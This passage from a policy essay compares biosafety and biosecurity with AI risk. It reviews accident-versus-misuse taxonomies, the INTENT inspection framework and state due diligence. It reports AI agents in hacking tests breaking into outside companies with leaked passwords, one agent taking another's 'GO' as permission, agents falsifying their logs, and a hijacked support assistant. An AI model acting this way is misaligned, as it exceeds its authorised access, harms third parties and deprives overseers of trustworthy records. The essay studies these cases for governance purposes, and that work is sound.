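Better vetting might have made a difference. According to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case*, a panel of experts authorised by a federal judge to report on Ivins's mental health concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from such work. But investigators can also suspect the wrong person. The FBI had spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The contents page of the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) lists a section on his elimination as a suspect,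 and the government paid him a settlement of about $5.8 million.

The attack also killed people the sender may not have meant to harm. Two postal workers in Washington died after sorting machines squeezed spores out of sealed envelopes. For them, the missing protection was ordinary workplace safety.

### What officials can do before they know the cause

Doctors in Sverdlovsk acted against the anthrax outbreak without knowing its source. After bacteriologists confirmed the disease on 11 April, medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households. From the middle of the month, clinics offered a vaccine to about 59,000 people, and roughly 80 per cent of them took at least one dose. These measures made sense whether the source was bad meat, a broken filter or an attack. A better theory of the source would mainly have helped the doctors decide whom to treat first.

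A laboratory can also stop work, seal the room, check its stocks and preserve its records before establishing what happened. Investigators may use the same door log to trace an accident or a theft. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) note in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* that inspectors still compare inventories, access logs and equipment records largely by hand, and suggest that AI could help find discrepancies.

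Intent matters more when officials have to predict what will happen next. A laboratory leak ends when someone replaces the faulty filter, but a person who mails a pathogen may do it again. This distinction does not hold for AI agents, because an agent with no hostile purpose may still try another route when the first one is blocked. A security team that discovers an agent carrying out an attack nobody requested should therefore cut the connection, cancel the stolen passwords and look for other ways the agent could get in, as it would with a human intruder. The team can decide later whether to call the event an accident.

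### Safety and security in AI organisations

In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on biosafety levels. It first applied the third level to a model in 2025. The main measures made the model's weights harder to steal and made it harder for people to use the model to develop weapons, and in biology most of these measures would count as biosecurity rather than biosafety.

In AI, "safety" often refers to unintended behaviour and "security" to protection from attackers, and different teams commonly work on each. Governments use the words less precisely. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, but that its work would not change. The government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

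The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation. He wanted the centre to promote American innovation and examine demonstrable risks, such as those involving cybersecurity and biological or chemical weapons.

Britain explained its institute's new name in terms of which harms deserved priority, and the United States explained its own change largely in terms of regulation. Neither government argued that unintended behaviour had become less dangerous. Five months after the British change, the renamed institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The names are therefore a poor guide to what the institutes study. They could still affect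 how officials see a case, since an office that looks mainly for criminals and hostile states may be slow to recognise an attack that nobody requested.

### An AI agent as a hazard and as an insider

WHO points out that a vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood. Similarly, stored model weights do nothing until someone runs them. A developer that runs a model on an isolated machine is treating the model as a hazard to contain.

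Once the model has tools and a task, it also resembles an insider, WHO's term for someone with a legitimate presence in a facility, such as an employee. The retailer's agent works through the company's accounts, and the agent in the tobacco laboratory controls the robots, so neither has to break in to do damage. WHO tells laboratories to identify everyone with direct or indirect access to dangerous material, including students, engineers and IT staff, but it lists only people. Its chapter on AI covers misuse, invented answers and bias, but not AI systems with their own access.

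Layered containment carries over to AI, but the layers need different weaknesses. Laboratories often install two air filters in series in case one fails. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. An AI agent, unlike a spore, might search for a weakness that its barriers share. If it finds an administrator's password that opens both, the second barrier adds almost nothing. Someone should therefore test the barriers against an active intruder.

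Anthropic's hacking tests, which were online by mistake, had even less protection than that. As at Sverdlovsk, one oversight removed a barrier that everyone else relied on.

Vetting is harder to apply to AI, because a model has no debts or criminal record to check. Testing is the nearest substitute, and in some ways it is better than a background check. A developer can put the same model through thousands of situations, which no employer could do with a job applicant, and can read everything it writes in use. But test results are reliable only if the model behaves the same way outside the tests. Mythos 5 published its malicious package because it wrongly believed that it was still in a simulation. Each new version of a model also needs its own vetting, much like a new employee.

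WHO suggests having two employees remove biological material from storage together, which reduces mistakes. Two copies of one AI model would be a much weaker check, since they are likely to make the same errors. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent accepted another's "GO" as permission. A person, or at least a different model, should approve the most dangerous steps.

Near-miss reporting transfers more easily to AI. WHO defines a near miss as an incident with no adverse consequences that staff still need to report so the laboratory can prevent a worse one. A lost security pass counts, whoever was at fault. By the same standard, the warning signs at OpenAI in late May were near misses. A good reporting system would have brought them to the people who restarted the tests, without anyone having to prove what the agents were trying to do.

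Publishing such reports is riskier in AI than in biology because AI models train on public text and could learn from an account of how another model escaped. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they had drawn a wrong inference from a published paper. Developers might therefore share the full details of an escape with one another and with governments, and publish only a shorter account.

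### The INTENT framework

The Biological Weapons Convention defines weapons largely by purpose, which outsiders can rarely prove. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) proposes that inspectors look instead at how a facility operates, using indicators of technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency.

Inspectors would score a facility from 1 to 4 on each indicator and average the results. A Tier 1 facility has strong oversight and follows the rules. Tier 2 research is probably peaceful, but its safeguards are inconsistent. A Tier 3 facility clearly violates safety or security norms, conceals or poorly documents its research, or does unexplained work that poses a credible risk. A Tier 4 rating means there is strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, and it could be grounds for a formal investigation.

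Bijl and colleagues treat malice and negligence together because missing safeguards endanger other countries in both cases. They also expect governments to accept a graded score more readily than an accusation of making weapons. The method would have suited Sverdlovsk, where the missing filter and the secrecy were both signs of danger, whatever the staff intended. It would probably have worked less well for the anthrax letters, because the army's institute could have had good committees and training and still employed one dangerous scientist.

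Averaging the scores could also let good paperwork hide a serious failure of containment. A facility that scored 1 on three indicators and 4 on technical risk would average 1.75, which rounds to Tier 2. Inspectors could avoid this problem by investigating any facility that scores 4 on even one indicator.

Bijl and colleagues warn that combining safety and security "can blur the line between unintentional failures and deliberate violations" and could stretch limited resources across very different priorities. A laboratory in a poor country might lack a safety committee because it has no money, and a high score could make it look suspicious. They therefore want richer countries to help with training and equipment alongside the scheme. The blurring does little harm when an inspector is deciding whether to look more closely or to stop dangerous work until someone repairs a filter. It would be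 unfair for a court to use the same score to decide on punishment.

The four indicators can be applied to an AI laboratory with few changes, as OpenAI's hacking tests show.

| Indicator | Warning signs in a biology laboratory | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Technical risk | Dangerous microbes without good reason or adequate containment | Models skilled at hacking, with weakened safeguards and a route to the internet |
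| Executive oversight | Weak leadership, no safety committee, poor training | Leaders did not know about the agents' message board |
| Negligence | No safety plan, risk assessment or staff vetting | Monitoring software existed but was not running |
| Transparency | Hidden protocols, refusal of audits | OpenAI published an account and admitted METR, but after the attack |

An inspector might score these at 4, 3, 3 and 1, for an average of 2.75, close to Tier 3. The scores are illustrative, but the inspector could reach them without asking whether OpenAI or its agents had intended anything. A company could also improve its average by being open after the damage was done.

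None of the indicators measures how the AI agents themselves tend to behave. Two developers could have identical committees and safety plans even if only one of their models tried leaked passwords. An AI version would need a fifth indicator based on tests of the model's behaviour. It would also have to cover more than the developer's premises, because AI agents work in customers' systems, whereas microbes are mostly used inside the laboratory. An inspection of the developer would not reveal, for example, that a clinic had given its agent full administrator rights.

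Finding inspectors would be difficult in either field. Bijl and colleagues acknowledge that the convention has no trained auditors or evaluation protocols for their scheme, and that companies may fear espionage. AI developers would have similar fears about their model weights. Inspectors of an AI laboratory would have unusually full records, since a computer can store everything an agent writes and does. But METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of the record, so the logs would have to come from software that the agents could not edit.

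## Misuse and accident as categories of AI risk

Laboratories can run biosafety and biosecurity through one office because many of their measures work whether a release is accidental or deliberate. AI researchers make a similar distinction between misuse, in which a person deliberately causes harm with an AI system, and accident, in which no one involved intended the harm. The division affects which specialists study a risk, which measures governments consider and how databases count incidents. It works well when a criminal orders an attack, but less well when an AI agent breaks into a computer to help it finish a lawful task.

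### How the split arose

In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which defined accidents in machine learning as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might push a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out ways to clean, or knock over a vase because doing so let it clean faster. Both were accidents under the definition, although only the first was a blunder by the robot.

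*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) surveyed the attacks that people might carry out with AI. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe described a prevailing approach that divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. People worried about misuse looked for lessons in biotechnology and other dual-use fields, while those worried about accidents turned to engineers, who tried to make systems easier to understand and less likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions.

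### The structural objection

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. A misuse analyst wants to change a malicious person's motives or keep the technology away from them, and an accident analyst wants engineers to be more careful or more competent. But changing one person's behaviour would sometimes do little to reduce the danger. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

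They apply this to a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected her early enough to prevent the crash by emergency braking. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. A more cautious engineer might have left the brake on, but the next engineer would have faced the same pressure. The criminal case also focused on the last step before the crash. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, while the safety driver, who had not been watching the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

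AI can also affect the incentives around it. Suppose AI improves data analysis enough for one country to track another's missile submarines. The second country might escalate early in a crisis because it fears losing its ability to retaliate. AI would have made nuclear war more likely even if every AI system had worked as designed and nobody had misused one.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer structure as a perspective to add to misuse and accident. It works poorly as a third category because it overlaps with the other two. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident by their definition and also had structural causes. Structural causes such as incentives contribute to most accidents and much misuse, so an estimate of what share of AI risk is "structural" would mean little.

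Four developers disclosed that their agents had broken into outside companies during hacking tests in 2026, which suggests a cause beyond one careless team. Competition to release models may have left too little time for safe testing. Anthropic and Meta had also used the same outside firm to provide their test environments, which explains part of the pattern.

### Krueger's case against the dichotomy

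The machine learning researcher David Krueger (2023) argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that people should stop dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, at least without caveats. He writes about existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning catastrophes that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, but most of his argument also applies to smaller harms.

Krueger thinks "accident" and "misuse" both misdescribe how an AI catastrophe would probably happen. "Accident" suggests an unpredictable event, whereas he expects companies to deploy dangerous systems recklessly when they should know better. "Misuse" suggests a villain who sets out to destroy the world, and almost nobody wants that. He writes that most people are somewhat selfish and will trade some risk to the world for a large personal benefit. The resulting disaster would be foreseeable but unintended.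 He compares it to climate change and worries that calling such a disaster an accident would absolve the people who developed and deployed the technology.

The law deals with this middle ground through recklessness and negligence, but a scheme with only two boxes has no obvious place for it.

### The replies

Several readers defended part of the distinction in the comments on Krueger's post. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people can still blame someone for an accident, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. To him, "structural" sounds more like an excuse, as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger agreed this was a good point, but feared that blaming developers would suggest they only need to be more careful, when incentives would keep pushing them to be less careful.

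Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, proposed a simple test. If an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, kills everyone, did the people who turned it on want that to happen? Byrnes finds the question useful because newcomers tend to assume that any talk of AI catastrophe is about people who want one, even after he has repeatedly explained that he means something else.

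The test is easy to apply to the retailer whose agent stole a price database, because nobody at the company wanted a break-in. It is harder to apply to OpenAI's tests, in which the staff wanted their agents to attack something, but not Hugging Face. Krueger raised a general version of this problem when he called intentions "incomplete specifications". Whether people wanted an outcome can depend on how much detail the description of it includes.

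Rob Bensinger offered a rule for cases that mix misuse and accident. If someone tries to become a dictator with the help of an AI system but cannot control it, he would count the catastrophe as an accident, because the person's goal made no difference to the result. That is sensible for an engineer studying how people lose control of AI systems, but a criminal's intent would still matter in court if he told an agent to rob one bank and it disabled a whole country's payment system instead.

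By the end of the exchange, Byrnes and Krueger were closer to agreement than the post's title suggests. Byrnes maintained that a fairly solid line separates an AGI doing what its designers specifically intended from one doing what they never wanted. But he agreed that accident and misuse are not a good dichotomy for existential risk. His example was a war in which both sides use AGIs as they intend and humanity dies in the crossfire. He would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse, and neither AGI would have departed from its designers' wishes. Krueger clarified that he objected to pairing the terms more than to the terms themselves.

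### Later schemes

Later taxonomies mostly keep a category for deliberate harm and divide the rest differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, has four categories. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realising it. Structural risks arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing only one of them would not have prevented the harm.

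In their 2023 taxonomy, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell classify risks to whole societies first by accountability. If no single actor is responsible, they call the problem diffusion of responsibility. Otherwise, the type depends on what the system's makers expected and wanted. An AI product may have a much bigger effect than its makers expected, or a worse one. The makers may also know about the harm and allow it for profit. Critch and Russell call this wilful indifference, and it comes close to the middle ground that Krueger found missing. Criminals or states may also use AI as a weapon.

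The MIT AI Risk Repository codes risks that other authors have described. It codes each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, and by intent, meaning whether the harm is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. The first release, in 2024, contained 777 risks. AI systems caused about 51 per cent of them and humans 34 per cent. About 35 per cent were intentional and 37 per cent unintentional, and the original authors had left intent unclear for the rest. These shares reflect what authors write about, not how often harm occurs. The repository has since grown to 1,725 risks.

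The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international panel of experts, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Because the EU's AI Act regulates products, it instead requires providers of high-risk systems to consider the risks of both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

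Two other schemes deal with AI agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) distinguishes an errant tool, which exceeds its user's wishes, from a bad tool, which helps a malicious user do harm faster and on a larger scale. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) first classifies harm by whether the operator intended it. It then divides unintentional harm by its source in the agent, the operator or the environment, and intentional harm by its target, such as individuals or computer systems.

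| Scheme | Deciding question | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | What drives the harm? | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks |
| Critch and Russell | Who is accountable, and what did they expect or want? | Six types, from diffused responsibility to weapons |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Who or what caused the risk, and was the result expected? | Human or AI; intentional or unintentional |
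| International AI Safety Report | Does the harm come from malice, a failing system or wider social effects? | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks |
| EU AI Act | Did the use depart from the intended purpose, and was that foreseeable? | Intended use, reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| Riedl and Desai | Did the user want the harm? | Errant tool, bad tool |
| Chocron and colleagues | Did the operator want the harm? | Unintentional harm by source, intentional harm by target |

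### The four test cases

The schemes classify a directed attack similarly, such as a criminal ordering an AI agent to hold a hospital's records to ransom, but they differ more on the other three cases. Several entries below are inferences from the definitions, and Critch and Russell's types apply only by analogy, because none of these cases harms a whole society.

| Scheme | Unrequested attack: the retailer's agent steals prices | Hijacked agent: a stranger's e-mail redirects it to the payroll file | Careless deployment: the clinic's agent deletes appointments |
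|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Misalignment if the agent registered the harm, otherwise a mistake | Misuse, if the stranger counts as a user | Mistake |
| Critch and Russell | Worse than expected, or wilful indifference if the company knew | Criminal weaponisation | Worse than expected |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | AI; intentional or unintentional | Human and intentional, or AI and unintentional | Human or AI; unintentional |
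| International AI Safety Report | Malfunction | Malicious use | Malfunction |
| EU AI Act | Probably intended use | Mainly a cybersecurity problem | Possibly foreseeable misuse |
| Riedl and Desai | Errant tool | Neither fits well | Errant tool |
| Chocron and colleagues | Unintentional, from the agent | Unintentional, from the environment | Unintentional, from the operator |

The MIT entry for the retailer depends on whether the agent's or the company's expectations count. The agent logged in with a leaked password to reach the price database, so the break-in was an expected result of its steps and "intentional" applies. The retailer did not expect the break-in at all, so the word does not apply from the company's point of view.

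The EU entry for the clinic is odd for a different reason, because misuse under the Act doesn't require a bad motive. If the provider had sold its agent for use with limited access, a clinic that gave it full administrator rights may have misused it, even if it only wanted to clean up a server. The Act's category of misuse could therefore include both a criminal's ransom demand and a clinic's careless server maintenance.

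### Malfunction and effective pursuit of an unwanted goal

The clinic's agent failed at its task because it mistook a live database for an old copy, while the retailer's agent succeeded in collecting the prices. Calling both events accidents, or malfunctions, hides the fact that technical progress would affect them differently. A more capable agent would be better at telling a live database from a copy, but it would also be better at finding leaked passwords. The retailer's problem could therefore get worse as the technology improved, unless developers also made the agent less inclined to use those passwords.

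Evidence from 2026 supports keeping misuse and accident separate. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued the attack, so a better ability to recognise real targets would not have prevented it.

The errant-tool category is wide. Riedl and Desai's examples include a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees, and a hypothetical agent that phones in a bomb threat after a simple request about getting out of a boring class. They analyse such cases using the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A human assistant told to send a document by courier for no more than $100 may choose the courier, because such reasonable choices are part of the job. An assistant who spends $150 may owe the extra $50 personally. An AI agent has no money to repay the excess, and no agent could have the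 authority to make a bomb threat, because a user cannot authorise a crime.

In 2025 Riedl and Desai thought it increasingly unlikely that an agent with a harmless objective would find and carry out a plan that overtly hurt anyone. They reasoned that developers train models to infer what users want and to avoid dangerous tasks. The intrusions of 2026 weaken that forecast but do not refute it, because the best-documented ones happened in hacking tests, where the objective was itself an attack.

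Google DeepMind's scheme handles this better than most because it separates misalignment from mistakes, but applying it requires deciding what the system knew. For example, Mythos 5 published a malicious package after concluding that it was in a simulation. This might count as a mistake, or as misalignment if one suspects that the model reached that conclusion because it gave it an excuse to finish the task.

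The scheme also misses some harms, because it defines both misuse and misalignment as going against the developer's wishes. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one, costing the user $25, because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent has done what its company wanted and the user has asked for nothing improper, so the loss is neither misuse nor misalignment in DeepMind's sense, and it is not an accident either.

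### Sorting 9,001 incidents

A taxonomy can be hard to apply to real events. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) sorted 9,001 incidents since January 2016, drawn from three public databases, to find out whether companies warn investors about AI harms before they happen. It compared 1,901 of these incidents with the company's filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission from before and after the incident. Half of the 1,901 belonged to a type of risk that the company did not disclose at either point.

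An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each incident's record and the linked news articles. It chose one of the MIT repository's 24 risk types for each incident and had to support the label with an exact quotation. The first rule for doubtful cases put an incident under "malicious actors and misuse" if a person had deliberately used AI to harm, and under misinformation or system safety if the system had failed or misbehaved on its own.

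A separate label compared how the system was used with the purpose its provider presented. The model recorded misuse if the deploying organisation, a user or a third party had used the system in a way that departed from that purpose, and noted which of them it was. If people had used the system for its evident purpose, the incident counted as "within purpose", even if errors, bias or bad design caused the harm. "Unclear" was only for material that did not show how anyone had used the system.

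Under this rule, a company that ignored repeated warnings about its product and a company that took every precaution could both have incidents labeled "within purpose". Allmendinger and colleagues told the model not to judge whether a misuse was foreseeable, because that is a legal question. This made the coding more consistent, but the label doesn't show the recklessness that worries Krueger.

They measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A human coder checked 100 incidents, and agreement with Opus 5.5 was 0.92 across the labels. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents. Over three runs, agreement between the two models was 0.88 to 0.90 on risk type, but 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed the system. None of these scores is for the misuse label alone. The human check is better evidence,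 although it is small, because the two models come from the same developer and may share blind spots.

High agreement shows that coders can apply a rule consistently, but the categories it creates may still be awkward. For example, a political fake counted as disinformation, a form of misuse, if a known campaign or government made it, while a single fake with no identified source counted as false or misleading information. An investigator who later found the culprit could move the incident into the misuse category, though nothing about the fake or its victims had changed.

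### How the sample and the categories change the result

Misuse made up 43 per cent of all 9,001 incidents but only 8 per cent of the 1,901 that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to filings. System-safety incidents made up 13 per cent of the full set and 30 per cent of the matched set. The main reason for these differences is that no company was named in 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents, often because the culprit was an unknown fraudster. Someone who saw only the matched incidents might conclude that misuse was a minor problem.

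The matched sample also excludes companies that did not file with the Commission, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It therefore can't show how common unrequested attacks are among the developers that have disclosed the most about these attacks.

Measured disclosure also depends on how broad the risk categories are. Allmendinger and colleagues grouped disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and the centralisation of power as "social system harms". Companies failed to disclose the risk type in 98 per cent of these incidents, compared with 33 per cent of system failures. When the researchers replaced the 24 risk types with seven broader domains, the figure for social system harms fell to 58 per cent, although the filings were the same. Under the broader domains, a company that warned about inaccurate chatbot answers was counted as having warned about damage to public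 debate as a whole.

These social system harms partly overlap with structural risk. A government that uses AI to spread propaganda acts intentionally, and the coders counted it as a malicious actor. A search engine that gradually deprives independent newspapers of readers may harm the same public without anyone intending it.

### A hijacked agent in both categories

The study includes a real case of hijacking. In April 2026, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new e-mail addresses. The accounts they took over included the Obama White House's. Allmendinger and colleagues classified this as a security vulnerability in an AI system, a category they group with system failures. But under their rule for the misuse label, an attacker who acts on or through a system is a third party misusing it, so the incident also qualifies as misuse.

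The AI Incident Database, one of the three sources, lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers of the assistant. Allmendinger and colleagues list only Meta, because Meta ran the assistant under its own authority and the hackers exploited it.

Chocron and colleagues classify all prompt injection as unintentional harm, the opposite of what most of the other schemes do. They acknowledge that an outside attacker is the most direct cause, but they want to trace a harmful agent back to the account that runs it, and the owner of a hijacked agent has no reason to hide. A police officer looking for the attacker would classify the same case as a crime.

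Both classifications can be correct. The stranger who planted the instructions misused the agent, and the agent was defective because it treated a stranger's text as a command. Each problem needs its own response, and a scheme that allows only one label per incident will leave one of them unrecorded.

### The case for keeping the categories

Another reader of Krueger's post, zeshen, defended the distinction between misuse and accident with an example about guns. If an actor fires a real gun thinking it is a prop, the remedy is a better safety procedure on the film set. School shootings call for legislation and security, and deaths in war call for better relations between countries. Treating all of these as "gun harm" would make it hard to choose a policy. Krueger conceded that the distinction might help in some very limited contexts, but he thought AI was highly unlike guns. An AI agent does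 differ from a gun in that it can search for another target without a person directing it, but different causes of harm can still call for different remedies.

Discussing extreme risks in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue that misalignment, harmful use, organisational failure and competition need not have the same causes or require the same safeguards, although they can interact. Google DeepMind chose its four categories partly because they call for different measures. A developer can counter misuse by restricting who gets dangerous capabilities and watching for suspicious requests, but to counter misalignment it has to train the system differently and also guard against the system itself.

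The tracing method that Chocron and colleagues propose is the clearest example of how an operator's intent determines which technique investigators need. Investigators would plant distinctive text where a harmful agent will read it, then ask the company hosting the underlying model to search its logs for that text. An honest operator passes incoming text to the model unchanged, so an unusual string of characters is enough. But a malicious operator can paraphrase the text first, which destroys the string, so investigators would have to build their signal into information that the agent needs for its task.

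Even here, the operator's intent may not determine which method investigators need. The weaker method relies on an honest operator's agent doing nothing to disguise itself, but METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their records. If an agent began rewriting what it read before passing it on, investigators might need the stronger method even though nobody at the company was hiding anything.

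### Deterrence, liability, engineering and statistics

Criminal penalties can deter only someone who is considering a harmful act. The distinction between misuse and accident works well for identifying that person in the directed attack, and also in the payroll case if we count the stranger as well as the firm running the agent. In the retailer's case, no employee was contemplating a crime, so there was no one for criminal penalties to deter, though the prospect of paying damages might still persuade the shop to choose its agent more carefully.

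The split is much less useful for deciding who should pay. A harm that nobody intended may still be somebody's fault, as the Boeing crashes show, and a court would have to ask what the company could have foreseen and which precautions it skipped. Calling the deleted appointments an accident answers neither question, and calling the payroll theft misuse does not clear the firm if it had ignored an easy way to stop its agent from obeying strangers. Intent still affects how severely a court should punish someone.

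Engineers can keep the split between misuse and accident if they divide "accident" further. To prevent the clinic's loss, they would check whether the agent can tell live data from copies, and keep backups. To prevent the retailer's break-in, they would block the agent's lawful route in a test and see what it tries next. To test resistance to hijacking, they would hide hostile instructions in ordinary e-mail. An agent could pass any one of these tests and fail the others. The retailer's agent might ignore every planted instruction and still use the leaked password, because nobody had to trick it into doing so. Narrower access would help in all three cases, but it could be neglected if each category had its own team and nobody was responsible for shared measures.

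Statistics lose too much information when each case must be coded as either misuse or accident. Allmendinger and colleagues already use separate fields for the risk type, the relation to the intended purpose and the identity of any misuser. They also record whether a person approved the harmful act, watched it happen, used the system as a tool, or had no chance to intervene. Researchers could find possible unrequested attacks by searching for cases in which a system acted within its intended purpose but against its operator's intent, and nobody could intervene. Another field could record what the operator knew beforehand, but coders working from news reports would often have to leave it blank.

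## State due diligence and Security Council Resolution 1540

What someone knew beforehand also matters when one government complains about another. If an American company's AI agent breaks into an Australian government computer, Australia could claim either that the break-in was an act of the United States or that the United States failed to take reasonable steps against a break-in by a private company. International lawyers call the second a failure of due diligence. An AI agent that acts without orders will rarely be acting for a state, but the company that operates it is nearly always under some state's jurisdiction.

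### When an act belongs to a state

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on state responsibility that courts now largely treat as binding customary law. Under these articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as its ministries and army. It is also responsible for the conduct of private parties who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct it later adopts as its own.

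In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels. But the Court would not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States without proof that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. An AI agent therefore does not act for the United States merely because its developer is American or sells software to the Pentagon.

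The answer changes if the operator is a government agency. Suppose a defence ministry asks an AI agent to gather public shipping data, and the agent breaks into a foreign port's computers for more. The ministry could not avoid responsibility by showing that nobody ordered the break-in, because a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The Commission wrote that rule with officials in mind, but a court that treated the agent as the ministry's equipment would reach the same result. The articles also do not generally require intent. Some individual rules may, such as the ban on coercing another state, but lack of intent would be a much weaker defence for the ministry than for a person accused of computer crime.

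### From Trail Smelter to the climate opinion

A state's duty to prevent harm by private parties grew out of a dispute about air pollution. A privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted over the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, and it ordered controls on the smelter's emissions. Nobody at the smelter had intended the harm, but the tribunal said little about what a state must know before it is responsible, because Canada had already agreed to pay for proven damage.

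In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, the ICJ held that a state must not "knowingly" allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Albania's control over its waters did not prove that it knew about the mines, but the Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because only Albania could have investigated there. The Court concluded that Albania had watched the strait so closely that it must have noticed the minelaying, and that it had time to warn the ships. Albania had to pay compensation for failing to warn them, although the Court never established who had laid the mines.

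Also in 2001, the Commission adopted separate articles on preventing transboundary harm. They cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences". The risk can be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disaster. The state where the activity takes place must require authorisation, have the risk assessed and inform the states likely to be affected. In an emergency it must notify them "without delay and by the most expeditious means". The articles are not a treaty. Their reference to physical consequences fits harm from fumes better than harm from copied files.

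In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river the two countries share. The ICJ said that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules and enforce them vigilantly against public and private operators. It found no proof of unlawful pollution, but it held that Uruguay had breached a treaty between the two countries by failing to give proper notice before authorising the mills. A state can therefore breach a duty to notify even when nobody has proved any harm.

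The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change applied the duty of prevention to greenhouse gases. The court described the standard as stringent because the threat is so serious, but accepted that what a state must do varies with its means and the available science. A state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and this one concerned the environment, so it is only an analogy for AI.

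### The elements of due diligence

These authorities point to five elements, although no single judgment sets them out in this form.

1. **Risk.** The activity could cause sufficiently serious harm abroad, judging by likelihood and severity together.
2. **Knowledge.** The state knows of the risk or has reason to know. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), the ICJ dated the duty to prevent genocide from the moment a state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it.
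3. **Capacity.** The state is able to influence the activity. A rich state with strong regulators has to do more than a poor one.
4. **Reasonable measures.** The state makes suitable rules and enforces them.
5. **Notification.** The state warns others in time for them to protect themselves.

A state that has done what it reasonably could to prevent harm does not breach its duty of due diligence, even if the harm happens. The standard applies in the same way whether or not anyone intended the harm, so a government can apply it to a smelter, a minelayer or an AI agent.

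Governments disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. In 2015, a UN group of government experts included it among voluntary norms of behaviour. Britain said in 2021 that states had not yet done enough in practice to establish a binding rule. Australia holds that a state should take reasonable steps to stop an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to stop it. A claim about AI agents is hard to make under this wording, because a private company's break-in is not usually an internationally wrongful act. The *Corfu Channel* wording, about acts contrary to other states' rights, is easier to satisfy, but states also disagree about whether a remote intrusion violates sovereignty.

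### What Resolution 1540 requires

Security Council Resolution 1540 replaced some of this uncertainty with written duties concerning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains that the existing treaties were a patchwork with different members, and that private manufacturers, shippers and brokers were increasingly supplying weapons-related goods and knowledge. The Council adopted the resolution on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every member state.

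The main duties appear in the first four paragraphs of UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004).

| Paragraph | What states must do | Does the duty assume a wrongdoer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give no support to non-State actors that attempt to develop, acquire or use these weapons | Yes |
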